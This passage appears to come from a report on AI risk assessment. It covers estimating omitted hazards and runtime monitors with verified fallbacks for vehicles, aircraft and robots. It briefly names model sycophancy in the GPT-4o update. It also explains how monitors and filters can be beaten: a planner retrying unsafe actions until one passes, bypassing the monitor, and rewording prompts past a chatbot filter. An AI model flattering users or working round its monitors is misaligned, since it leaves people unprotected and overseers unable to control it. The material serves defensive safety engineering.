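The extremism score fell slightly, and the model's accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. Both changes are small, but they are a reason to rerun the old tests whenever a developer changes a model to address a new hazard.

OpenAI published the scores without a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the October release. It began sending sensitive conversations from other models still in use to safer models. This is a practical way to protect people while a developer decides whether to retrain or withdraw an older model.

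### How new categories get onto shared lists

A company can also learn of a new class of hazard from other people's experience, if someone collects it. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe a database of 247 industrial uses of AI that they built from reports by HSE staff and an anonymous survey. HSE staff continue to add to it, and inspectors can search it for similar applications. One entry, for a language model that writes safety documents, lists over-reliance on its output as a risk.

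New information is easy to add to the database because a single report is enough for an entry. But entries are classified by attributes such as industry, technology and scale, while respondents describe risks in their own words, so several factories could report the same unfamiliar hazard in different terms without anyone connecting the reports.

Software may not find the connection either. Chambers and colleagues ran descriptions of how companies use AI through a program that groups texts by topic without fixed categories. The groups overlapped, and some runs produced a single group and left everything else out. The team then got better results with a model that sorts the descriptions into categories people have defined. But a model of that kind could not identify a class of hazard that nobody had defined yet, so someone would still have to read the reports.

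The survey also found that companies widely use generative AI to support risk assessment, and the researchers list inaccurate assessments among the risks. A language model that drafts a hazard list from existing documents may well omit a class of hazard that appears in few of them.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most frameworks cover two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nine of the 12 scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%.

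Meta has the clearest process for adding new categories of risk. It plans regular exercises with experts to identify new threats, allows for entirely new areas of risk, and commits to designing tests for them. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that this process applies only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so a model that makes part of an attack much easier might not qualify. An early version of OpenAI's framework had a team for "identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk", but the current version has dropped this commitment.

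Some developers set conditions that are hard for a new hazard class to meet. Cohere leaves out the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously because it considers the research immature. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is measurable. This requirement can become circular, because developers may not work on measuring a risk until they have decided to track it. OpenAI began its work on emotional reliance with a definition and developed the measurements afterwards, which is a better order for a new class.

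OpenAI also requires a tracked risk to be severe, and its harm to be sudden or irreversible. Emotional reliance usually builds over many conversations, so it would often fail the last requirement, though some of its consequences could be permanent. OpenAI added it to the release tests by a different route, as it did with sycophancy.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so the scores don't measure everything a developer does about new hazards. The researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its published commitments. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a commitment in its framework. OpenAI admitted in its account of the GPT-4o update that its reviews of general model behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its reviews of the risks it already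 tracked.

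## Whether a list of hazards can be shown to be complete

After the factory adds deliberate manipulation of inputs to its hazard list, the manager may ask whether anything else is missing. The answer affects the whole safety case, because the estimate of total risk is the sum of the risks from the listed hazards and leaves out any others.

People who call a hazard list complete may mean that they considered every item in a scheme they chose, that the scheme covers every hazard, or that whatever they missed is too small to matter. These claims need different evidence.

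### What each claim would need

Assessors can prove that they worked through a scheme. If a HAZOP team divides the vehicle into eight parts and applies seven guide words to each, an auditor can check that all 56 boxes on its worksheet are filled. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) similarly measures the completeness of a data set by how far it covers the scenarios relevant to the stated safety goals. Somebody has to list those scenarios first, so a data set could score 100% and contain nothing about a scenario that the list omits.

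Filling in the scheme's boxes, however many, cannot prove that the scheme covers every hazard, because a single hazard that fits none of them would disprove it. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) compiled a list of AI hazards from the research literature and tried it on a power-grid application. They acknowledge that this first version mainly covers deep neural networks, and they plan to extend it. A company with another kind of AI could consider every entry and still miss the hazards peculiar to its system.

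A scheme can also be logically exhaustive without being much help. For example, every accident with the factory vehicle happens while it is either moving or standing still. That division leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help anyone think of particular hazards, such as the vehicle being parked across a fire exit.

The claim that the omissions are too small to matter is closest to what the manager needs to know. Statistical evidence for it can come from how often separate searches find the same hazards, how often new kinds of incident appear, or how long the system has run without harm, as in the earlier bounds on failure rates. The manager also needs to know roughly how severe the missing hazards could be, which is hard to estimate when nobody has described them.

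### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers cars in which nothing has broken but the sensors or software are not good enough for the situation. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. For many people who test cars, a pedestrian wearing reflective strips on a dark road was probably in that set until Kidd and Spivey's trials made the hazard known. If a maker corrects the problem, the scenario is no longer hazardous for that maker's cars.

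In the process that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, engineers first test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones, evaluate the remaining risk, and keep searching once the cars are on the road. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the maker must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but must use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

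ISO 21448 requires a maker to argue that the remaining risk is small, not to prove that its catalogue contains every hazardous scenario. Statistical testing can support this argument because a test car on ordinary roads meets unlisted scenarios about as often as customers' cars will. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that the standard provides no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

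The remaining risk may be spread over a great many rare scenarios. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them could then cost more than any maker can afford. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a hazardous scenario once in 100,000 miles on average and a test fleet drives three million miles. The fleet would have about 30 such encounters, so it could reveal at most about 30 different scenarios.

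| Kinds of hazardous scenario, all equally common | How often each kind arises | Share of kinds the fleet meets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1 million miles | 95% |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 million miles | 3% |

If the maker corrects every fault the fleet has revealed, it removes 95% of the risk when there are ten kinds of fault, but only 3% when there are a thousand. The maker can tell these cases apart by looking for repeats, since most of the 30 encounters repeat an earlier one in the first case and hardly any do in the second. Two older statistical methods use repeats to estimate how much a search has missed.

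### Estimating what two teams missed

Two teams that search separately for hazards can estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between their lists. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team has found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the first team has found about two-thirds of the total, which must then be about 60:

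N ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 remain unfound. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives a more careful formula that also gives the margin of error. For these numbers it gives about 12 unfound hazards, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the teams could easily have missed as few as 6 or as many as 18.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. A shared checklist breaks both assumptions. Suppose the factory cell really has 100 hazards, and both teams use a checklist that prompts them to think of 50. The first team finds 36 of those 50 but only 4 of the others. The second finds 27 and 3. If the teams are otherwise independent, the expected number in common is

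50 × (36/50) × (27/50) + 50 × (4/50) × (3/50) ≈ 20

The teams would again report 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, and conclude that about 10 were missing, when the true number missing is 50. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most dramatically when both searchers miss a group of items that is much harder to find, though they still consider a low estimate better than none.

Teams that draft their lists with the same language model would also have this problem. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a language model can draft a HAZOP for a portable water-production system, with experts reviewing its coverage. Such a review can catch only the omitted hazards that the experts know about.

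The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of electricians and the other of psychologists, they may find few of the same hazards even if together they find nearly all of them. With three or more searches, statisticians can allow for some of this dependence, as the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes. But no number of searches will reveal a blind spot that all the teams share. Software engineers use the method to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that these estimates are sometimes extremely high or low.

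### Two contractors and one hazard list

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied capture-recapture to real hazard lists. Two contractors were competing to supply Britain's Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each analysed the hazards of its own design. Independent safety auditors compared the lists halfway through this phase and again at the end.

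| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| First contractor's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Second contractor's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, the estimate implied that less than one hazard remained unfound. The contractors followed the same safety standard and used similar techniques, which Caseley and colleagues count in favour of the result. For capture-recapture, this similarity is a reason for doubt, because two teams with the same standard, similar checklists and similar experience would tend to produce the same list whether or not it was complete.

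The estimated total also fell by about 20 during the project. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs developed, or the contractors may have changed how they divided hazards into entries. In either case, the population the auditors were counting changed between counts.

Deciding which entries match takes judgement too. One contractor listed "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and inadequate manuals. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimate would have been about 55 hazards, about four of them unfound.

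The contractors also disagreed about how severe the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. For two hazards, one contractor's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Some of the disagreement reflected real differences between the designs, such as more toxic materials in one of them. Still, if two competent teams can differ this much about a hazard they have both described, an estimate that one hazard is missing gives little assurance that it is minor.

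### How much the methods differ

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) found much less overlap between two methods used at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five members of staff spent two hours on a structured brainstorm and listed 61 risks. Five others with similar jobs spent six hours on a form of failure analysis and listed 72. Fewer than half the risks on each list had at least a partial match on the other. If each partial match counts as half a match, capture-recapture gives an estimate of about 190 risks in total, which would leave about 80 on neither list.

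The groups agreed no better on serious risks. The failure-analysis group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and the brainstorming group had not fully identified any of those 12.

Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, and could have shown that they had gone through every step. But the diagram covered only work that the service controlled directly. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, and both workshops largely missed it. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the method. Neither group mentioned the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The estimate of 190 is therefore a poor guide to risks outside the diagram, even if it accounts well for those inside it.

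Some of the difference between the lists probably came from who did the analysis and how much time they had. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and found few of the same risks. Caseley and colleagues describe trials where, in one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In those trials, HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. Comparing a list with accident reports is a useful outside check, but it covers only hazards that have already caused accidents.

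In the mining study, Hassall and colleagues compared four methods on driverless haulage, automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant, and report that each "identified similar information". The similarity may be due to the study's design, because the same eight or nine people used all four methods in one day and could carry ideas from one to the next. At the warfarin service, a separate group used each method.

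The mining study also compared participants' opinions of the methods, not the number of hazards each method found or missed. Average ratings for effectiveness ranged only from 3.70 to 3.96 out of 5, and the researchers had no follow-up survey from the haulage workshop. More usefully, participants said that the simple brainstorm relies on people who know what has gone wrong before, which makes it hard to use on a new system. This is a serious limitation for AI, where a small company may only have time for a brainstorm.

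### Estimating how many incidents will be new

A record of incidents gives a different kind of evidence, because incidents happen whether or not anybody foresaw them. Suppose the factory has sorted 200 incidents by kind, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use a formula from the 1950s, the Good-Turing estimate, for the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations:

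12 / 200 = 6%

This works because each recorded incident can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 199. For 12 of the 200, none of the others is of the same kind. An incident picked at random therefore has a 6% chance of being a kind not found among the rest, and the next incident should have about the same chance of being new. With only 12 one-off incidents, luck could easily move the estimate by two or three percentage points.

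Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing, while Good-Turing estimates how often they will cause incidents. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether the gap matters, but it doesn't measure the severity of those incidents. If the factory has 100 incidents a year, about six should be of a new kind. Meeting a target of one collision in a million years would then require that fewer than one in six million of those new incidents end in a collision. A record of 200 incidents is far too small to show that.

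The estimate also depends on how finely the factory sorts its incidents. If it puts every near miss with a person into one category, few incidents will be unique. If it separates them by clothing, lighting and posture, 40 of the 200 might be, and the estimate would rise to 20%. Pal and colleagues first sorted data from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, such as walking. When they also separated the data by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, they had 78 categories, and more of the data fell into categories with too few examples.

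The factory should decide on its categories before it starts counting incidents. One sensible rule is to treat two incidents as the same kind if the same correction would have prevented both.

### When the hazards themselves change

Both estimates assume that the set of hazards stays the same. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* calls such a population "closed", meaning that no animals enter or leave between the two catches. Some searches meet this condition well. Webster and Kemp describe two reviewers who searched a fixed set of about 8,000 papers for relevant studies and found 271 between them. The formula suggests that they missed about four.

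A factory that keeps changing its AI has no such fixed collection. Suppose it replaces the camera model with an agent that can book lifts, and a tenth of the agent's incidents involve a lift. None of the 200 recorded incidents does. Even if the old estimate still holds for the other nine-tenths, the share of incidents that are new will at first be about 15%:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154

The old estimate was reasonable for the old system. The factory can't correct it in advance, because that would require knowing how often the new hazards cause incidents, and those incidents haven't happened yet.

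The Good-Turing estimate treats incidents as random draws, but an attacker who knows what the factory defends against will look for something else. The next attack is therefore more likely to be new than the estimate suggests. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about advanced AI systems, which may themselves discover and exploit previously unknown ways of failing.

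### Causal models, taxonomies and foresight

If counting can't show that the list is complete, assessors can try to improve the scheme. The safety engineer Simon Burton argues that causal models make claims of completeness more rigorous, though some uncertainty remains. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes one such model. It describes, in a form that software can check, the conditions inside and around a system under which it can operate safely.

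In a simple causal model for the factory's camera, clothing and lighting might affect the contrast between a person and the background, which in turn affects detection. With four kinds of clothing, five levels of light and three floors, software could list all 60 combinations and check that engineers had dealt with each. At this stage, the check is thorough only for the factors and categories included in the model.

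The causal part adds predictions that engineers can test. If clothing matters only because of contrast, the camera should miss people equally often at equal contrast, whatever they wear, and should miss fewer as contrast rises. Reflective strips raise contrast at night, so if the camera fails to detect people wearing them, as in Kidd and Spivey's trials, engineers can infer that their model lacks a cause. A checklist makes no such predictions, so engineers can't find its gaps this way. But someone still has to think of testing the strips, and a model that has passed every test so far may still lack a cause.

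Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to begin with what an AI system is and can do, and to rely less on commonly cited dangers. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely various chains of events are to end in an accident. Their taxonomy, derived from first principles, includes a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (the actions open to it). Assessors trace how each of these could lead to harm, and work backwards from harms to their possible sources.

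This could find hazards that have never caused an incident. An assessor who considers the agent's ability to book lifts alongside the factory's evacuation plan might realise that the agent could occupy a lift needed by someone who can't use the stairs. A study of past accidents with flatbed vehicles probably wouldn't suggest this hazard.

The framework samples hazards from across the taxonomy, so its coverage is broad but not exhaustive. Because AI lacks the failure records that older fields use, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as factors of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can give complete guarantees, and they recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for unforeseen risks. This is better than counting those risks as zero, but assessors must judge how much room to leave.

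Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, think developers give up too early on anticipating harms. They argue that calling a harm "unintended" means only that nobody anticipated it, and that developers could have anticipated many such harms with a systematic analysis. They demonstrate this with a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 20 groups of people and organisations with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses these might suffer and 1,159 hazards that could cause the losses, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

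At that price, a developer has little excuse for not looking. Two earlier cases also support the argument. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants before the explosion at Moerdijk. In both cases, somebody knew about the hazard, but the organisation had not turned that knowledge into a test.

The trail example doesn't show how many real harms such an analysis would catch, because Hong and colleagues did not compare their list with later incidents. A fair trial would fix the list before release and count how many later incidents it included. Judges would also have to decide how specific an entry must be to count as a match. One of the 50 merged hazards is that the system recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This arguably covers floods, wildfires and avalanches,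 but a developer who had read it might still not add avalanche warnings. Even if developers could foresee most hazards, their list would not be complete.

### Whether other fields have done better

No engineering field has ever proved a hazard list complete, yet people fly in aircraft and live near chemical plants. One objection to this discussion is therefore that it seems unfair to demand more of AI. The objection is sound if the demand is for proof, because a regulator who required proof would also have to ban aircraft.

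The usual reply is that slower-moving fields have a longer record of accidents to learn from. If a stable technology produced 200 incidents a year for 50 years, and only 12 of the 10,000 were one of a kind, the Good-Turing formula would put the chance that the next incident is of a new kind at 0.12%, compared with 6% for the factory's 200 incidents. A technology that changes substantially every year may never build up a record long enough to get far below 6%.

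The reply is weaker for the rarest and worst accidents, because older fields have often had no record of those either. In the 1970s, the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led a three-year study of the risk of a reactor meltdown for the American government. According to a history from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, such an accident had never happened, and limited data made the calculations uncertain. The study's summary nevertheless presented very low probabilities with great assurance. A review that the regulator commissioned in 1977 praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible".

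Long experience can also go out of date. The Moerdijk plant was part of an old industry that had many past accidents to learn from, yet its operators relied on outdated tests of the catalyst. Past experience is useful only to the extent that it still describes the system in use, and for AI very little of it often does. AI developers can fairly ask regulators not to demand proof that a list of hazards is complete, but they can't claim the level of confidence that decades of accident investigations justify in aviation.

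### A claim that can be defended

The factory could make a more limited claim that others can check. It might read like this:

> This list covers hazards to people from version 4 of the camera model, inside the fenced cell. Two teams searched separately for three days each, one using HAZOP and the other STPA, with no shared checklist. They found 50 hazards and estimate that they missed about 12, give or take 6. Neither team included a security specialist or considered night shifts. The claim lapses after twelve months, or sooner if the type of model changes, the vehicle leaves the cell, or an incident matches nothing on the list.

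A manager at the loading bay can see from the scope that the list is no use there. The account of the search matters more than the estimate, because it lets a reader judge whether the teams were independent enough for the estimate to be meaningful. The length of the search also matters, since finding nothing new in a month is much stronger evidence that the list is complete than finding nothing new in an afternoon.

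Companies may be reluctant to admit known gaps in a document that a regulator or a court might read. But the factory can use the gap about security specialists to decide whom to hire next, and readers should be suspicious of such a claim if it lists no gaps.

The last expiry condition is strict for a factory that expects 6% of its incidents to be of a new kind, because the list would lapse several times a year. The factory could instead set a limit on the number of new kinds. If the 6% is right, about three of the next 50 incidents should be new, and there is only about a 1% chance that eight or more would be. Eight would be a good reason to reopen the whole list and to look for a fault in the method that produced it. A single new kind of incident that could have killed someone should be enough to reopen the list.

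## Designs that limit how much must be reassessed

Good design may make most of this revision unnecessary. The factory vehicle endangers people because it is heavy and moves among them, whether a camera model, a reinforcement learner or a general-purpose model steers it. A hazard list written for the whole vehicle can therefore stay the same when the model changes. If a simple, separately verified safeguard stops the vehicle in time whatever the model does, the argument about collisions doesn't depend on the model.

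This argument works well for machines that can do harm in only a few ways, but it depends on their capabilities staying the same. If an agent gains the ability to book lifts, for example, it can do harm that no braking system will prevent.

### A monitor and a fallback

Engineers call this kind of safeguard runtime assurance. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, trace it to the Simplex architecture, a 1998 design for upgrading control systems safely while they run. It repeats a short cycle:

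1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. A monitor works out where that action would lead, using sensor readings and a model of how the machine moves.
3. The monitor checks whether the machine would still be in its safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which a fallback can prevent harm.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, a verified fallback takes over.
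5. The learned controller regains control once its proposals are safe again.

A car's fallback might be to brake, and an aircraft's might be a level turn away from closed airspace. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* requires the fallback to be simple and verified. This is feasible because the fallback only has to keep the machine safe, not do the machine's job. An alarm alone is not enough because, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it.

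### The factory vehicle's two metres

Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 + 1 = 2 m

The monitor must therefore act before an obstacle comes within 2 m. The reaction time must include every delay in the sensors, the monitor and the brakes.

This distance is enough only if the obstacle is stationary. The vehicle takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 m in that time. The vehicle therefore has to begin to stop when the person is 4.25 m away in order to be stationary before they reach it.

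For a stationary obstacle, some changes leave the argument intact and others break it:

| Change | Stopping distance | Does the 2 m setting still work? |
|---|---|---|
| New planner, with the monitor still limiting speed to 2 m/s | 2 m | Yes |
| Heavier load that halves the braking to 1 m/s² | 3 m | No |
| Glossy floor that cuts the braking to 1.6 m/s² | 2.25 m | No |
| Speed limit raised to 3 m/s | 3.75 m | No |
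| Learned detector in place of the monitor's laser scanner | 2 m, if it detects the person | Unknown until engineers test the detector |

With the heavier load and the old setting, the vehicle would still be moving at about 1.4 m/s when it reached the person, even though nobody had changed the model.

A new planner can also increase the risk to people if the laser scanners sometimes fail to stop the vehicle. If it steers the vehicle toward people more often than the old planner did, the scanners will have to stop the vehicle more often, so they will fail more often even if the fraction of stops they miss stays the same. The factory should therefore compare the number of forced stops before and after each update.

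### Conditions for leaving the model out

Wan and colleagues prove that a safety argument can exclude the learned controller under certain conditions. The chance of a safety violation during a run is then at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the chance that the monitor's estimate of the situation is ever wrong, εₜ is the chance that its check of the proposed actions goes wrong at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the verified design, including the fallback. The limit does not depend on the model's own error rate, so it holds even if somebody replaces the model mid-run. A worse model only makes the machine less useful, because the fallback takes over more often.

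The conditions for the guarantee are easy to break. Every command has to pass through the monitor, so an update that connects the planner directly to the motors voids the guarantee. Skipping the check when the model's confidence score is high also voids it, because a faulty model could produce a high score every time.

Repeated attempts can also get an unsafe action past the monitor. Suppose the monitor tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If the planner keeps proposing unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten attempts, and 92% after fifty. Wan and colleagues solve this by having the monitor work out a set of actions that are safe in every situation its sensors can't rule out. The monitor accepts only those actions, so repeated attempts don't make it more likely to accept an unsafe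 one.

No monitor can make up for sensors that don't show the danger. Wan and colleagues express this as

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor must distinguish an empty aisle from one where a person is hidden behind a pallet. α is the chance of wrongly allowing the vehicle through the occupied aisle, and β is the chance of needlessly stopping it in the empty one. δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and the monitor lets the vehicle through the empty aisle 95% of the time, it must also let it through the occupied aisle at least 85% of the time. Better software won't help, but the factory could move the pallets, add a sensor, or make the vehicle go slowly enough to be safe in both cases.

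### Learned parts inside the safeguard

A monitor made only of simple parts can be too cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design in which a conventional LiDAR detector checks a learned driving system. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. It is therefore guaranteed to find low obstacles only at short range, which limits the car's safe speed. The earlier design's only response to an obstacle the learned system missed was a full stop, even if the obstacle was in the next lane.

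Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the learned system's lane detection, so that the car brakes only for obstacles in its own lane. They prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection is correct and neither detector's output feeds into the other. The monitor must not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both the monitor and the detector.

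Because of this exception, the maker would have to test lane detection again after each retraining, which is some of the work the design was meant to avoid. In the test system, one end-to-end model produces both the lanes and the obstacle detections, so a single retraining could damage both. The car might then miss a parked vehicle and also place it in the wrong lane, a case the guarantee does not cover. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, though it still applies to obstacles moving away from the car.

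Waymo uses machine learning in the safeguard itself. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its driving model produces, and Waymo (2026) calls this layer "AI-based". Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment takes more than better AI. A separate learned check can catch mistakes that simple rules would miss, but Waymo has to reassess it like any other learned component. The layer also did not prevent one of Waymo's cars from passing a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, about a month after Waymo described the layer.

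Another design reduces the work of reassessment, although the safeguard still depends on the model. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) apply it to simplified collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. A table lists the correct advice for each situation, but the tables for full systems are too large for current aircraft computers. The researchers train a small neural network to reproduce the table, compare its output with every entry, and store the correct entries wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system looks for a stored correction before using the network.

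The best designs were right on at least 97% of entries, and the corrections covered the rest. The result was nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. A new network would need a new list of corrections, but a program can produce one by repeating the comparison. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, not the values between them. It also requires a complete set of correct answers, which the factory doesn't have for its camera pictures.

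### Tests on an aircraft and on robots

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safeguard on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of an AI controller and deliberately tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the edge of a closed airspace and a maximum force of 4 g. The safeguard did not switch abruptly to its fallback, a level 180-degree turn. It blended the two sets of commands:

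command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

The value of λ is close to 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. The safeguard completed all 14 test points over five flights. But the measured force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the safeguard's simplified model assumed. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which can lead to a stall. The safeguard did not control airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

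Tests on robots, in *CarryOn* (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026), had more varied results:

| Test | Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CarryOn*: real robot, added obstacle | Runs completed without contact | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering*: moving hazards | Runs with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
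| | Task success | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| *SAGE*: robots carrying a load | Collision steps per thousand | 127.5 | 1.9 |
| | Task success | 67.3% | 59.3% |

Twenty runs without contact are encouraging, but they are still consistent with a contact rate of up to about 14%. The moving hazards show that a safeguard can fall far short of a guarantee. Safety training alone was not enough either. On a separate benchmark in *CarryOn*, a model trained on nearly 20,000 safe demonstrations still broke the safety limits in 52.6% of runs.

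*SAGE* also shows the main benefit of the design, which is that developers can improve the model without weakening the safeguard. With a new training method and the same safeguard, task success rose to 71.0% and collisions fell to 0.5 steps per thousand. However, the collision safeguard does not protect people from falling loads. The robots' rate of dropping the load was still 20.8% with the new training, down from 37.4% with the safeguard and the original training.

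### Monitors in the nuclear regulator's report

Adelard's March 2026 report for Britain's nuclear regulator is cautious about monitors. It describes three types:

- Environment monitors check that the inputs are within the operating domain. A monitor can easily check a temperature, but it may be unable to tell whether a picture has suitable lighting. The factory could install extra lamps and a light meter instead. Adelard advises against relying heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, because such software depends on the training data too.
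- Health monitors look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. They usually depend on the model's own outputs, and Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability.
- Behaviour monitors keep the outputs within limits known to be safe. Tight limits are easier to check but give up some of the benefit of using AI.

In some systems every possible output is safe, so no monitor has to judge whether the AI is right. For example, the AI might control a valve that physically cannot open far enough to cause harm. Adelard adds that this alone doesn't justify using AI, because a random number generator within the same limits would be equally safe. The operator must also show that the AI is better than conventional alternatives.

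AI often does work that no conventional system can do, so Adelard expects the fallback will usually be a person. A person would be too slow for the factory vehicle. If they needed five seconds to take over, the vehicle would travel 10 m, so it has to stop first and wait for help.

For a fully autonomous system that plans long sequences of actions, Adelard thinks it is unlikely that anyone could list all the safe ones. Without such a list, a monitor could react only once the system had reached an unsafe state. Adelard would probably limit such systems to uses where everything they can do is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

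### Freezing the model

A simpler option is to stop updating the model. The factory's test results then still apply to the model in use, and no update can introduce new errors. This suits a machine that does the same job in the same conditions for years.

Freezing a model does not prevent drift, new uses or new knowledge about hazards. Adelard notes that even an update to another component can make the old test data unsuitable.

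Freezing also makes the original training data more important. According to Adelard, training on data focused on current conditions may give better performance at first, while training on more varied data may help the model handle later changes but make it somewhat less accurate. The factory should keep the means to retrain and test the model, because freezing it keeps its test results applicable but also leaves its faults in place.

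### Harms without a safe region

Advice has no equivalent of the vehicle's stopping distance, because the same sentence can be safe or dangerous depending on who acts on it. For example, a drug dose that is correct for an adult could kill a child. A developer can filter a chatbot's answers, but a filter that has to judge meaning will make mistakes. A user who keeps rewording a question, like a planner that keeps retrying, may eventually get a dangerous answer past it. Refusing to answer isn't always a safe fallback either, for example when someone urgently needs first-aid instructions.

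Physical fallbacks can be dangerous too. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash behind it. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting false alarms, delays and successful recoveries alongside task success, because a system that keeps stopping unnecessarily has not reconciled safety with usefulness. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) observe in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that switching to a traditional system at a safety threshold works for many types of AI but limits what the AI can do.

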